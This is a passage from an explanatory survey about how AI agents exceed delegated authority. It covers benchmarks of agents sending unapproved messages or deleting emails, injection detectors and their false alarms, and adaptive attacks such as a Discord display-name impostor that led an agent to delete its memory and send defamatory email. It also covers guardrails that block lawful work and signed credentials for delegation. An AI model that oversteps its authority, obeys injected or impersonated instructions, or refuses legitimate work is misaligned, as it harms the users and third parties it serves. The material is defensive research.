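An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody is trying to trick it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from outside the organisation and asks the agent to do an internal task that the user has delegated and to send the outsider a message that the user hasn't approved. In one scenario, a paralegal asks a general counsel's AI assistant to update the status of a patent matter and to tell an outside law firm that the company accepts a clause in a licensing agreement. Updating the status is routine record-keeping, but accepting the clause could bind the company.

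Every model nearly always did the delegated task. The share of scenarios in which it also sent the unapproved message varied widely:

| Model | User states only what the agent may do | User also requires sign-off for outside messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 0% |

The agents seem to have treated permission for one request as permission for the other because both arrived together. The refund agent could make a similar mistake if a claimant asked it to log a hotel bill and also to assure the hotel that the organisation would pay for next month's stay.

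A sentence from the user removed most of these errors, which makes it one of the easiest fixes in the literature. However, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that an agent with overly broad limits may refuse useful work, and their test didn't include outside messages that the user would have wanted sent. In a related experiment, past dealings with a colleague also made agents less likely to go beyond what the user had delegated.

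Newer models still make this kind of mistake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks. One example is an agent that was only supposed to suggest which emails to delete, but deleted some of them. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with three different sets of agent software and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the combination of model and software settings.

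In matched comparisons, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injections (17.6%). The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%). Agents also overstepped at similar rates whether or not the action did direct harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that current safety training may teach agents to avoid harmful outcomes more than to stay within what the user asked for.

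These rates include actions that no message requested, so they cover more than over-compliance with a false request. They don't measure under-compliance, because an agent that refused every task would never overstep. The tasks also come from known failures, so 19.2% isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use.

### A second reviewer that blocks real work

AuthorizationPairs measures both errors for a reviewer placed in front of an agent. Jing and colleagues tested eight systems on the 160 test contexts from its written scenarios, and two made no mistakes. These were Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning switched on and GPT-OSS Safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever written policy it receives. Qwen3Guard looks for harmful content, which a forbidden request such as an unauthorised refund doesn't contain, and it allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden requests along with all 80 lawful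 ones.

Two perfect scores are consistent with the argument that both errors are unavoidable, because the benchmark gives the reviewer the policy and a record of permissions that it can take as true. No context in the test contains a forged approval that looks just like a real one. The scores show that current models can apply a permission correctly when they have reliable evidence of it, but the refund agent's main difficulty is getting that evidence.

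The second part of the benchmark is harder. It takes 1,215 test requests from public examples for two access-control systems, OpenFGA and Cedar, and uses each system's own rules to determine the right answers. Jing and colleagues also combined reviewers so that a request went ahead only if all of them allowed it.

| Reviewer | Forbidden requests allowed, of 448 | Lawful requests allowed, of 767 |
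|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 261 | 656 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 757 |
| Safeguard | 12 | 588 |
| Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B | 1 | 648 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Safeguard | 0 | 586 |

For a check that blocks actions, the false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions it blocks, and the false-negative rate is the share of unacceptable actions it lets through. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B as a second reviewer removed the only wrong approval, which lowered the false-negative rate from 0.2% to zero. But Safeguard also vetoed 171 lawful requests, and the false-positive rate rose from 1.3% to 23.6%.

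Whether that is worth it depends on the costs. If blocking a lawful request costs one unit, the second reviewer pays off in this test only when a wrong approval costs more than 171 units. The test contains far more forbidden requests than most workplaces would see. If a share π of real requests is forbidden and the error rates stay the same, the break-even cost is

((1 − π)/π) × 171 × (448/767).

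This comes to about 100 units when half of all requests are forbidden and about 9,900 when 1% are. These figures are rough because they are based on a single wrong approval, but they show how quickly an extra reviewer stops being worthwhile as the share of honest requests grows.

A second reviewer can also prevent many errors while adding few. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B removed 260 of the 9B model's 261 wrong approvals and lost only eight lawful ones. The benefit depends on whether the new reviewer catches mistakes the old one misses, and on how many it adds. One of Safeguard's mistakes was to stop an employee from viewing an expense claim she had submitted. The policy let a submitter edit a claim and let an editor view it, but Safeguard failed to connect the two rules.

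Totals can also hide which people are worse off. When Jing and colleagues changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer format in one run, the model allowed 13 more lawful requests than before but rejected two it had previously allowed. One was a $75 refund to a customer's original card, approved by an employee with authority for refunds of up to $100. The researchers recommend that an organisation choose a set of requests that must always go through, and reject any guardrail change that blocks one of them.

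### False alarms on harmless text

Injection detectors usually screen the text that tools return before the agent reads it. If a detector flags a harmless record, the agent may be unable to finish its task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured how often fifteen detectors flag harmless text. Liu ran the correct sequences of tool calls from AgentDojo and from τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, without any attack, so all the text the tools returned was harmless.

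The detectors flagged anywhere from 0% to over 90% of harmless outputs. One detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message confirming a password update. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks because most tasks involve several tool calls. Most of its false alarms on such outputs seem to come from their format, since the rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% in a related test when Liu removed the field labels and left only the values.

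To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless text, then measured how many injections it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks hidden in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on text like the output of an agent's tools, caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and every one in τ-bench. At its normal setting, it raised almost no false alarms.

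A detector that does well on one benchmark may therefore do badly on another, so an organisation needs to test it on data from its own agent. False alarms are easier to measure this way than missed attacks, because the organisation only needs harmless records. Detectors also ranked similarly on false alarms in the two agent benchmarks. Detection rates are less reliable, because all the attacks in Liu's test were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to a detector would probably get more attacks through.

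How well Prompt Guard 2 detects injections depends heavily on the type of attack. Its two versions flagged at most 0.6% of harmless outputs in Liu's test and caught between 58% and 69% of the injections in the agent benchmarks at the 1% setting. On the emails in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's study, it did little better than guessing. Most of the injections it caught were explicit commands, whereas the phrase "approved by the department head" also appears in honest emails.

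### When honest data looks like an attack

Some newer guardrails ignore the wording and ask what caused the agent to choose an action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, start from the idea that the user's request should be the main reason for an important action, while in a successful injection some outside text takes over. They measure the influence of a piece of text X on an action Y by removing it:

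influence of X = log P(Y given the full context) − log P(Y given the context without X).

If a tool's output influences the agent's decision more than the user's request does, after an adjustment for length, the guardrail cleans the suspicious text and has the agent decide again. Kim and colleagues report that almost no attacks succeeded on two benchmarks and that the agent was about as useful as it was without a defence.

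*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) shows that an honest tool result can also have a lot of influence. Suppose a user asks an agent to send money to Alice. If the user gives Alice's account number, the payment depends mostly on the user's request. If the agent has to look the number up, the payment depends heavily on a tool result, although the user has authorised the same payment. Ahad and colleagues built 24 such cases and changed only where the required detail came from. They used their own reconstruction of the CausalArmor score because the original code wasn't available.

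The score moved towards "attack" in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The researchers also tested versions in which the action was unauthorised, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. These scored closer to "attack" on average, so the score contains useful information. But moving the account number from the user's request to a tool result shifted the score further, on average, than changing the recipient did. A threshold high enough to avoid every false alarm caught only 25% of the unauthorised actions with one scoring model and 37.5% with the other.

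The refund agent would be a difficult case for this method. It takes the amount, the receipts and the account number from the claimant's email, so outside text will strongly influence even its legitimate payments.

Ahad and colleagues tested two other guardrails on the same cases. One of them, AgentWatcher, uses a language model to apply rules to the most influential text. When the outside text agreed with the user, it flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones, but when the text conflicted with the user, it flagged all 48 actions. On a separate set of 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut successful attacks from 16% to 0%, but it also cut completed tasks from 60% to 28%. Reporting only the attack success rate would leave out the drop in completed tasks.

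The other guardrail, AttriGuard, checks whether the agent would still choose an action if outside text had less control over the agent. It blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones. The difference could be due to chance, so the test gives no evidence that AttriGuard could distinguish authorised actions from unauthorised ones. Its final review was stricter with unauthorised actions, but an earlier automatic check let more of them through without that review.

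These rates are for single decisions, but an agent can try something else after a block, so Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, 420 runs in all. When outside text conflicted with the user's instructions, AttriGuard reduced the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The authorised outcome rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, although that rise could be chance. Ahad and colleagues had predicted that AttriGuard would instead make users lose more of their authorised results in these conflicts.

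The agent's behaviour after a block made the difference. It went on to do what the user wanted after 12 of the 13 blocks of an unauthorised action, but after none of the nine blocks of an authorised one. A wrongly blocked refund may therefore stay unpaid even if the agent is free to try again. The sample is small and the researchers used only one fixed conflicting message, but the live result is a good reason not to treat the block rate for single decisions as a measure of a guardrail's final effect.

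### A test in which no attack succeeded

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much more encouraging result. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to attack Claude Code. The firm tried 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that would have led to stolen data, financial fraud or other irreversible harm. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%.

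The attacks were strong enough to work on some agents. The same set succeeded 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated reviewer switched on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the second figure may be out of date.

This is far from the 96.7% in the adaptive email test, partly because the attackers worked differently. Trajectory Labs used attacks tuned on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, and didn't revise them for each target, while the attacker in the email test could keep rewriting until the target gave way. Lack of revision can't explain the whole gap, because the emails tuned on Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at least 63% of the time on three models from OpenAI and Google without revision. The newer Claude models are probably harder to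 fool. The attackers also wanted different things in the two tests, and sending a stranger the user's passwords is easier to recognise as wrong than confirming attendance at a training course.

The 720 attempts also amount to fewer than 720 independent attacks, because each scenario was run ten times. By a common rule of thumb, something that never happens in n independent trials could still have a true rate as high as about 3/n. With 72 scenarios, that is about 4%.

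Trajectory Labs also didn't pair each fraudulent transfer with a similar one that the user had authorised, so the results don't show how many legitimate transfers the agents would have blocked. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so the agent can't be refusing everything. But people who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't, and most code changes don't depend on whether an email's claim of approval is true.

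## Deciding when to act, refuse or check

You can't tell from error rates alone whether a refund agent is too strict or too lenient, because the two errors cost different amounts. Paying a forged claim might cost the organisation $200, while blocking a genuine one might cost $10 in staff time and annoyance. The agent also needs a rough idea of how likely a given email is to be forged.

Let q be the probability that a request is forged, given everything the agent observes. Let L be the loss if the agent carries out a forged request, and B the cost of blocking a genuine one. The expected cost of acting is qL, and the expected cost of blocking is (1 − q)B. Acting is cheaper when qL < (1 − q)B, which rearranges to

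q < B/(B + L).

With L = $200 and B = $10, the limit is 10/210, or about 4.8%. The agent should pay a claim that has a 3% chance of being forged and block one that has a 6% chance, even though the blocked claim is 94% likely to be genuine. Elkan (2001) derives the general form of this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and similarly points out that it can be rational to decline a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate.

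### Paying for a check

Suppose the agent can also run a perfect check, such as looking the claim up in a complete and reliable record of approvals, at a cost of c. Once it has the result it makes no error, so checking costs c whether or not the claim is forged. Acting is cheaper than checking when qL < c, and refusing is cheaper than checking when (1 − q)B < c. The agent should therefore

- act when q is below c/L,
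- refuse when q is above 1 − c/B,
- check when q is in between.

If a check costs $1, the agent pays the refund without checking only when the probability that the claim is forged is below 0.5%, and it refuses without checking only when that probability is above 90%. The range in which it checks narrows as the cost of a check, c, rises, and disappears when c reaches BL/(B + L), which is $9.52 here.

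Whether a check is worthwhile depends partly on how long the agent must wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns one penalty to submitting a question, another to receiving the answer, and another to each period the task is on hold. In an example from *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a wrong repair carries ten times the penalty of a retry, and a question carries three times the penalty of a retry. The robot should then ask whenever its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question carries the same penalty as a retry, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it carries ten times the penalty, the robot should never ask.

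Real checks can also fail. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies a three-way rule of this kind to robots that take spoken-style instructions. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction and 4 for refusing a clear one. Asking about a clear instruction has a penalty of 1, but asking about an unsafe one has a penalty of 2, because a person who insists may talk the robot into it. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should refuse once the chance that it is unsafe exceeds 60%. That threshold would be 75% if the penalty for asking were 1 in both cases, so the robot should refuse sooner when checks are unreliable.

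### Actions that can't be undone

Now suppose an email asks the agent to wire $20,000 to an account from which the bank can't recover the money. In the table, B stays at $10 and c at $1, and only L changes.

| Loss from a forged request | No check available: act below | Check available: act unchecked below | Check available: refuse above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 90% |
| $2,000 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 90% |
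| $20,000 | 0.05% | 0.005% | 90% |

For the $20,000 transfer, the agent should act without checking only if fewer than one in 20,000 such requests are forged. The refusal limit stays at 90% because a perfect check prevents the loss as surely as a refusal does. As long as the check is reliable, a larger loss is therefore a reason to check more often, but not to refuse more often. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), on agents that act on speech, similarly treats a wrong action as worse the harder it is to undo, and recommends that agents commit to irreversible actions late.

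### Estimating the chance of forgery

The agent can estimate q by starting from the share of similar requests that are forged and adjusting for what it observes. Suppose 1% of emailed claims are forged, and this one asks for payment to an unfamiliar bank account, which is ten times as common in forged claims as in genuine ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by ten, from 1:99 to 10:99, so q rises to 10/109, or 9.2%. If the agent doesn't check the claim, it should now block it, though it would have paid at 1%. If only 0.1% of claims were forged, the same warning sign would raise q to about 1%, and the agent should still pay.

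Detector scores need a similar adjustment. Developers often train detectors on roughly equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, so a score of 95% assumes that half of all messages are attacks. If only 1% are, Elkan's formula for adjusting to a new base rate lowers the score to about 16%. The formula assumes that attacks and harmless messages each look the same as they did in training, which may not hold once attackers adapt.

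Asking a language model how sure it is can give a poor estimate. Derner asked small models the same question ten times and measured confidence by the votes, but these were often unanimous, which made them uninformative. If unanimous votes for "clear" are right less often than the limit requires, a robot that relies on them will never act. This happened with two of the six model configurations. Combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk solved the problem. The combined method carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions and had an average loss of 0.28 per household instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives. However, it needed eleven model outputs per decision, and its loss was significantly lower in only half of the comparisons in new settings.

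Telling the model how serious each error is does not replace calculating the limit. Derner cites studies in which stated penalties barely changed how often models abstained, or changed it in the right direction but by too little. Models that reason before answering did better in another study. An organisation can avoid the problem by having ordinary software apply the limits to the estimated probability.

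### When most alarms are false

When attacks are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it seldom flags genuine messages. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that the false alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance. Suppose 100 of 100,000 emailed claims are forged, and a detector catches 90% of them while flagging only 1% of genuine claims. It raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only 8.3% of its alarms are correct.

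The agent should still take these alarms seriously. An 8.3% chance is above the 4.8% limit, so blocking a flagged $200 refund is cheaper than paying it, and a $1 check is cheaper still. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every alarm is costly for security teams, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless.

Detector tests tend to hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. They then tested their own detectors on records of finished agent sessions. One had a seemingly good AUROC of 0.879, but with attacks in 2% of sessions, only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. With attacks in 0.1% of sessions, 0.4% were correct. If a refund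 detector's alerts were correct that rarely, q after an alert would be below even the 0.5% limit for a $1 check, and the agent should ignore the alert and pay.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. At the same 2% attack rate, 11.7% of this detector's alerts were correct when all the harmless sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9% were correct when they all resembled attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a detector that did almost perfectly on test data similar to its training data but blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related topics. An organisation's legal or security department may therefore get far more false alarms than its sales team.

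A stronger model can help, though not reliably. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's actions still serve the user's request. On sessions from AgentDojo, again assuming a 2% attack rate, 9.6% of its alerts would be correct with Llama 3.3 70B and 32.0% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On another benchmark, Claude did slightly worse than Llama (5.4% against 7.3%).

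### How common are real injections?

There seems to be no published figure for how often emailed approvals are forged. The best counts of prompt injections come from the web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from an October 2025 web archive for nearly 4,000 known injection phrases. After manual review, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 8 per million. More than half of the phrase matches were false positives, such as tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

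This count is a poor estimate of how often agents encounter dangerous requests. It misses injections with unfamiliar wording and includes some from site owners trying to keep AI crawlers away. Google did a similar scan and reported in April 2026 that most of the injections it found were pranks, search-engine tricks, helpful guidance or attempts to deter AI agents. Few aimed to steal data, and those were crude. The number Google classed as malicious rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

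Other channels look much riskier. *Context Matters* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,984 downloadable "skills" (add-ons for AI agents) that found critical security flaws in 13.4% of them. The flaws include malware and prompt injections, but not every flaw is an attack. Even so, an agent that used the same base rate of attacks for web pages, add-ons and emails would be badly wrong about at least one of them.

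An organisation could audit its own past claims instead. Finding no forgeries in 600 audited claims would suggest a forgery rate below 0.5%, by the 3/n rule of thumb. Showing that the rate is below 0.005%, the limit for acting unchecked on the $20,000 transfer, would take about 60,000 claims with no forgeries. Most organisations will never have that much evidence about their rare, irreversible actions, so they have good reason to check every such action.

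### Attackers respond to the limit

The agent's policy can change q because it affects what attackers send. If the agent pays every claim under $50, forgers have a reason to submit claims for $49. An audit of last year's emails may therefore give a poor estimate of q for next year.

Suppose a forgery costs $20 to make and pays $200 if it succeeds. If the organisation catches a share d of forgeries, the forger's expected profit is

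200(1 − d) − 20,

which is positive until d reaches 90%. In general, attacking stops paying when the catch rate exceeds 1 − (cost of an attempt)/(gain from success), a condition that Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026) derive in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*. An employee who risks being fired for a false claim has a much higher cost than $20, so a lower catch rate may deter them. An anonymous outsider has little to lose.

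Automation makes deterrence harder. If a forger can reuse a $20 template for 100 claims, each attempt costs 20 cents and the organisation has to catch 99.9% of them to deter forgery. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), a study of attacks on trading agents, estimates that generating a false news item with a language model costs less than a cent, and the same item can influence every agent that reads it. Google expects attacks to increase as automation makes them cheaper and as agents become more capable and therefore more valuable targets.

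Average catch rates can mislead, because attackers choose which forgeries to send. An agent might catch 95% of forgeries overall but only 60% of those that quote a real claim number. A forger who found this out would always quote one, for an expected profit of $60 per attempt. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) models such a "best-response attacker", which puts all its effort into the attacks the defender handles worst.

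In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their attacks to each defence. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most had reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were detectors, and the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Deterring the $20 forger would require a success rate of 10% or less.

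These attackers had advantages that a real forger may lack, including plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence scores. The later experiment, in which an adaptive attacker succeeded in 96.7% of email scenarios, suggests that attackers can succeed with fewer advantages. One successful message in the study by Nasr and colleagues claimed that company policy required deleting a tracking file after rescheduling a meeting. They argue that detectors couldn't flag such messages without many more false alarms. They still see some value in detectors, which block unsophisticated attacks. A forger would therefore need more effort to succeed.

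### Keeping up checks when nothing is wrong

A perfect check on randomly chosen claims can deter forgers if it covers enough claims. If the agent checks just over 90% of emailed claims, the $20 forgery loses money on average. Forgers who know this will stop, and q will fall towards zero. But if the agent then applied the three-way rule to each email separately, it would stop checking once q fell below 0.5%, and the forgers would come back. To keep deterring them, the agent has to keep checking even though most individual checks look like a waste of money.

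Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a policy and the other responds. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) use one to work out which combination of finding weaknesses early and repairing them after an attack deters an attacker most cheaply. Under some conditions, the defender does best to pay for only one of these or for neither.

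Checking refund claims to deter forgery isn't always worth the cost either. Checking 90% of claims costs an average of 90 cents per claim, while paying every claim without checking costs an average of $200 times the share that are forged. The checks are worthwhile only if more than about 0.45% of claims would be forged without them. An organisation that has always checked its claims can't estimate that share from its own records, because the checks may have deterred forgeries.

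### Whose losses count

An organisation that blocks a genuine refund still owes the $200, so it hasn't saved that money. The employee bears the cost of waiting, and an agent that leaves out this cost will be too strict. If the delay costs the employee $100 in late-rent charges on top of the organisation's $10, B is $110 and the limit for paying without a check rises from 4.8% to about 35%.

A rule for when an agent should act can be too lenient if it leaves out other people's losses. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that an agent reading a colleague's email may leak a third party's data. In tests described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who didn't own the agents asked them for private emails, and the agents disclosed 124 email records. The people named in such records could suffer most of the harm with no say in how cautious the agent should be.

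The operator, the company that runs the agent for its customers, could set limits that are too strict for them, because a publicised fraud could damage its reputation while it may never hear about a late refund. A reasonable division of responsibility would let users decide how much weight to give the losses they bear themselves, while operators and the law set minimum protections for everyone else.

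Whoever decides how serious each kind of error would be should do so before the agent reads any messages. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) recommends defining "high impact" in a policy tied to particular tools or actions, rather than letting the model guess from the wording of a request. Otherwise an attacker could make a large transfer look like a minor correction.

It may be better not to assign some obligations a numerical penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of purchasing agents under environmental rules, found that stating a financial penalty can turn a legal duty into a calculation that favours breaking it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) rules out any external action when authorisation is unknown, though the agent may still ask for authorisation. This ban protects people whose losses are hard to quantify, but someone still has to decide how much evidence makes an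 authorisation "known", since evidence rarely brings q to exactly zero.

### Why one limit doesn't suit every task

Suppose an organisation applies the 4.8% limit to everything its agent does. A request to confirm a meeting has a 10% chance of being forged, and a mistaken confirmation would cost $5. The agent refuses, which has an expected cost of $9 and avoids an expected loss of 50 cents. It also sends $20,000 in response to a transfer request that has a 1% chance of being forged, accepting an expected loss of $200 to avoid the $9.90 expected cost of refusing.

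Limits should therefore vary with the action and often with the amount. In Elkan's credit card example, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, and approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the payment. The bank should approve a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is below about 15%, but a $10,000 payment only if that chance is below about 2.1%.

Limits based on amount give attackers a reason to split a large theft into small ones. If a forger could use one template to get 100 refunds of $200 before anyone noticed, the organisation could lose $20,000. An agent that treated each claim as a separate $200 risk would be far too lenient.

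## Checking the sender with signatures and credentials

The $1 check in the earlier examples always gave the right answer. Real checks cover narrower questions, and cryptography is best at checking whether a message comes from the holder of a particular key. An attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular key holder, device or service made a statement. The most common kind is a digital signature.

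Suppose the department head wants to sign her approvals. Her software generates two linked numbers, a private key that stays on her device and a public key she can give to anyone. To sign an approval, the software computes a short fingerprint of the text, called a hash, and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature. The refund agent's software checks the signature against the text and the public key. If someone changes $200 to $900 in a signed approval, the hash changes and the check fails. With a sound signature scheme, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

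A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message. It doesn't prove that the message is true, that the signer had the authority to issue it, or that the key wasn't stolen. A copy of a signed message also passes the check, so the signature alone can't show that an approval is new.

The agent also needs to know who owns the key used to check a signature. A forger can generate a key pair in a second and name it after the department head, so an email that supplies both a signature and the key to check it doesn't show who sent it. The organisation has to keep a list of its approvers' public keys somewhere that claimants can't edit.

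Such a list, like the ledger of approvals, lets the agent tell a genuine approval from a forged one, because a forger without the key can't produce an approval that passes the check.

### What an email address shows

Most organisations already use a weaker form of signing for email, based on three standards. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. With DKIM, the sending server signs each message with a private key, and the domain publishes the matching public key. DMARC checks these results against the domain in the visible "From" address and lets the domain's owner ask receiving servers to reject mail that fails.

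If the refund agent's mail server enforces all three standards, a stranger can't easily send mail from the organisation's own domain. But the sending mail server holds the signing key and signs whatever a logged-in user sends, so mail from a thief who has taken over an employee's account will pass. Mail from a stranger who registers a similar-looking domain and sets it up properly will also pass. None of the standards checks that the name displayed beside the address is the sender's real name.

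### An impostor with the owner's name

Chat platforms such as Discord give each account a permanent number and a display name that the account holder can change. *Agents of Chaos*, the February 2026 study in which agents disclosed email records to people who didn't own them, shows the risk of agents relying on display names.

Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, memory and tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine and file storage, could run any command on the machine, and communicated with its owner and other people by email and Discord. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

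One of the Kimi agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another person repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users, but Ash refused and referred them to Chris. The person then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account number had not changed and refused again.

The impostor next opened a new private channel with Ash under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation there and accepted the name without further checks. It then followed the impostor's instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings and character description. The impostor also changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to tell Ash about an invented emergency, and Ash emailed defamatory claims about a named person to its whole mailing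 list.

The agents were better at dismissing claims of authority typed into a message. In another test, an agent rejected more than fourteen variations of fake system tags and override commands. A display name may seem more trustworthy because the platform supplies it, even though the account holder chooses it.

The researchers suggest writing the owner's account number into the agent's standing instructions, so the agent could check a sender's account number against it in every Discord channel. They warn that this becomes much harder when an agent works across several platforms without stable identifiers.

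The study shows that this failure can happen but doesn't estimate how often. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. A later web version of *Agents of Chaos* adds that the set-up didn't follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that its agents aren't meant for use by several people.

### Tokens for acting on someone's behalf

The refund agent also needs credentials of its own. An access token is a string that a service issues to software to let the software act in a user's account. With OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for issuing these tokens, someone can, for example, give an app access to their calendar without giving it their password. The refund agent might present such a token to the payment system with each transfer.

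The token shows the payment system that the agent may make transfers, but not that the department head approved this one. An agent that believes a forged email will therefore present a valid token, just as Hardy's compiler had valid permission to write to the billing file.

Tokens can also be leaked or stolen. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that anyone who obtains a bearer token, the most common kind, can use it. Organisations often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a private key, so a thief would need both. Many people also give agents their passwords, which makes the agent's requests indistinguishable from the person's. According to *AI Identity* (2026), using unmodified OAuth for agents makes the problem worse, because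 developers either reuse the user's token or issue broad, permanent keys.

A delegation credential records which agent is acting, for whom, and within what limits. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes building such credentials on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, a related standard for confirming who a user is. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends that each token identify both the agent and the person it acts for. When one agent passes work to another, the second should get no more permissions than the first, and preferably fewer. Cancelling a delegation should also cancel any others that depend on it.

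The same rules would work for people. If the department head goes on leave and the refund policy lets her delegate, she could sign a credential allowing her deputy to approve claims of up to $500 until she returns. The agent's software would check her signature on the credential and the deputy's on the approval, so the agent would no longer have to guess whether a deputy's approval counts.

The Coalition for Secure AI also recommends attestation for high-risk agents themselves, which means checking that an agent's running code and model match a signed list. This would catch an attacker who replaced the model. It wouldn't help with the refund email, because an agent that accepts a false claim is still running the approved code.

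### Standards still in draft

Standards for agents are less mature than the standards they build on. *AI Identity* reported in April 2026 that when one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service along the way trace the authority back to a person. A relevant draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards, was still at an early stage. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, cites several other IETF drafts, including one on agents that use OAuth on behalf of users. In a March 2026 submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described the identity infrastructure agents depend on as "still maturing in its use and deployment".

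NIST's own project on agent identity is still at the planning stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper, proposed applying existing identity standards to agents. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session page, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September, and Booth (2026) published a blog post on agents, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, in October. According to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST was still seeking comments in November and had not yet published the draft project description.

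An organisation can sign refund approvals without waiting for shared standards, because it controls both the department heads' keys and the software that checks their signatures. Such standards matter more for messages between organisations.

### Signed payment mandates

Online shops similarly need to know whether a customer authorised an agent's order. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol for this purpose in September 2025. The customer signs a mandate, a record of what the agent may buy. If the customer is present, they sign for a particular basket at a particular price. If they will be away, they can instead sign conditions, such as two concert tickets for no more than $300, and the agent may buy once an offer meets them.

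A mandate for a particular basket is hard for an attacker to exploit, because any change to the items or price invalidates the signature. A mandate that sets conditions instead is easier to exploit. A fraudulent site could advertise an offer that meets them, such as two tickets for $290, and the agent would be within its mandate when it paid.

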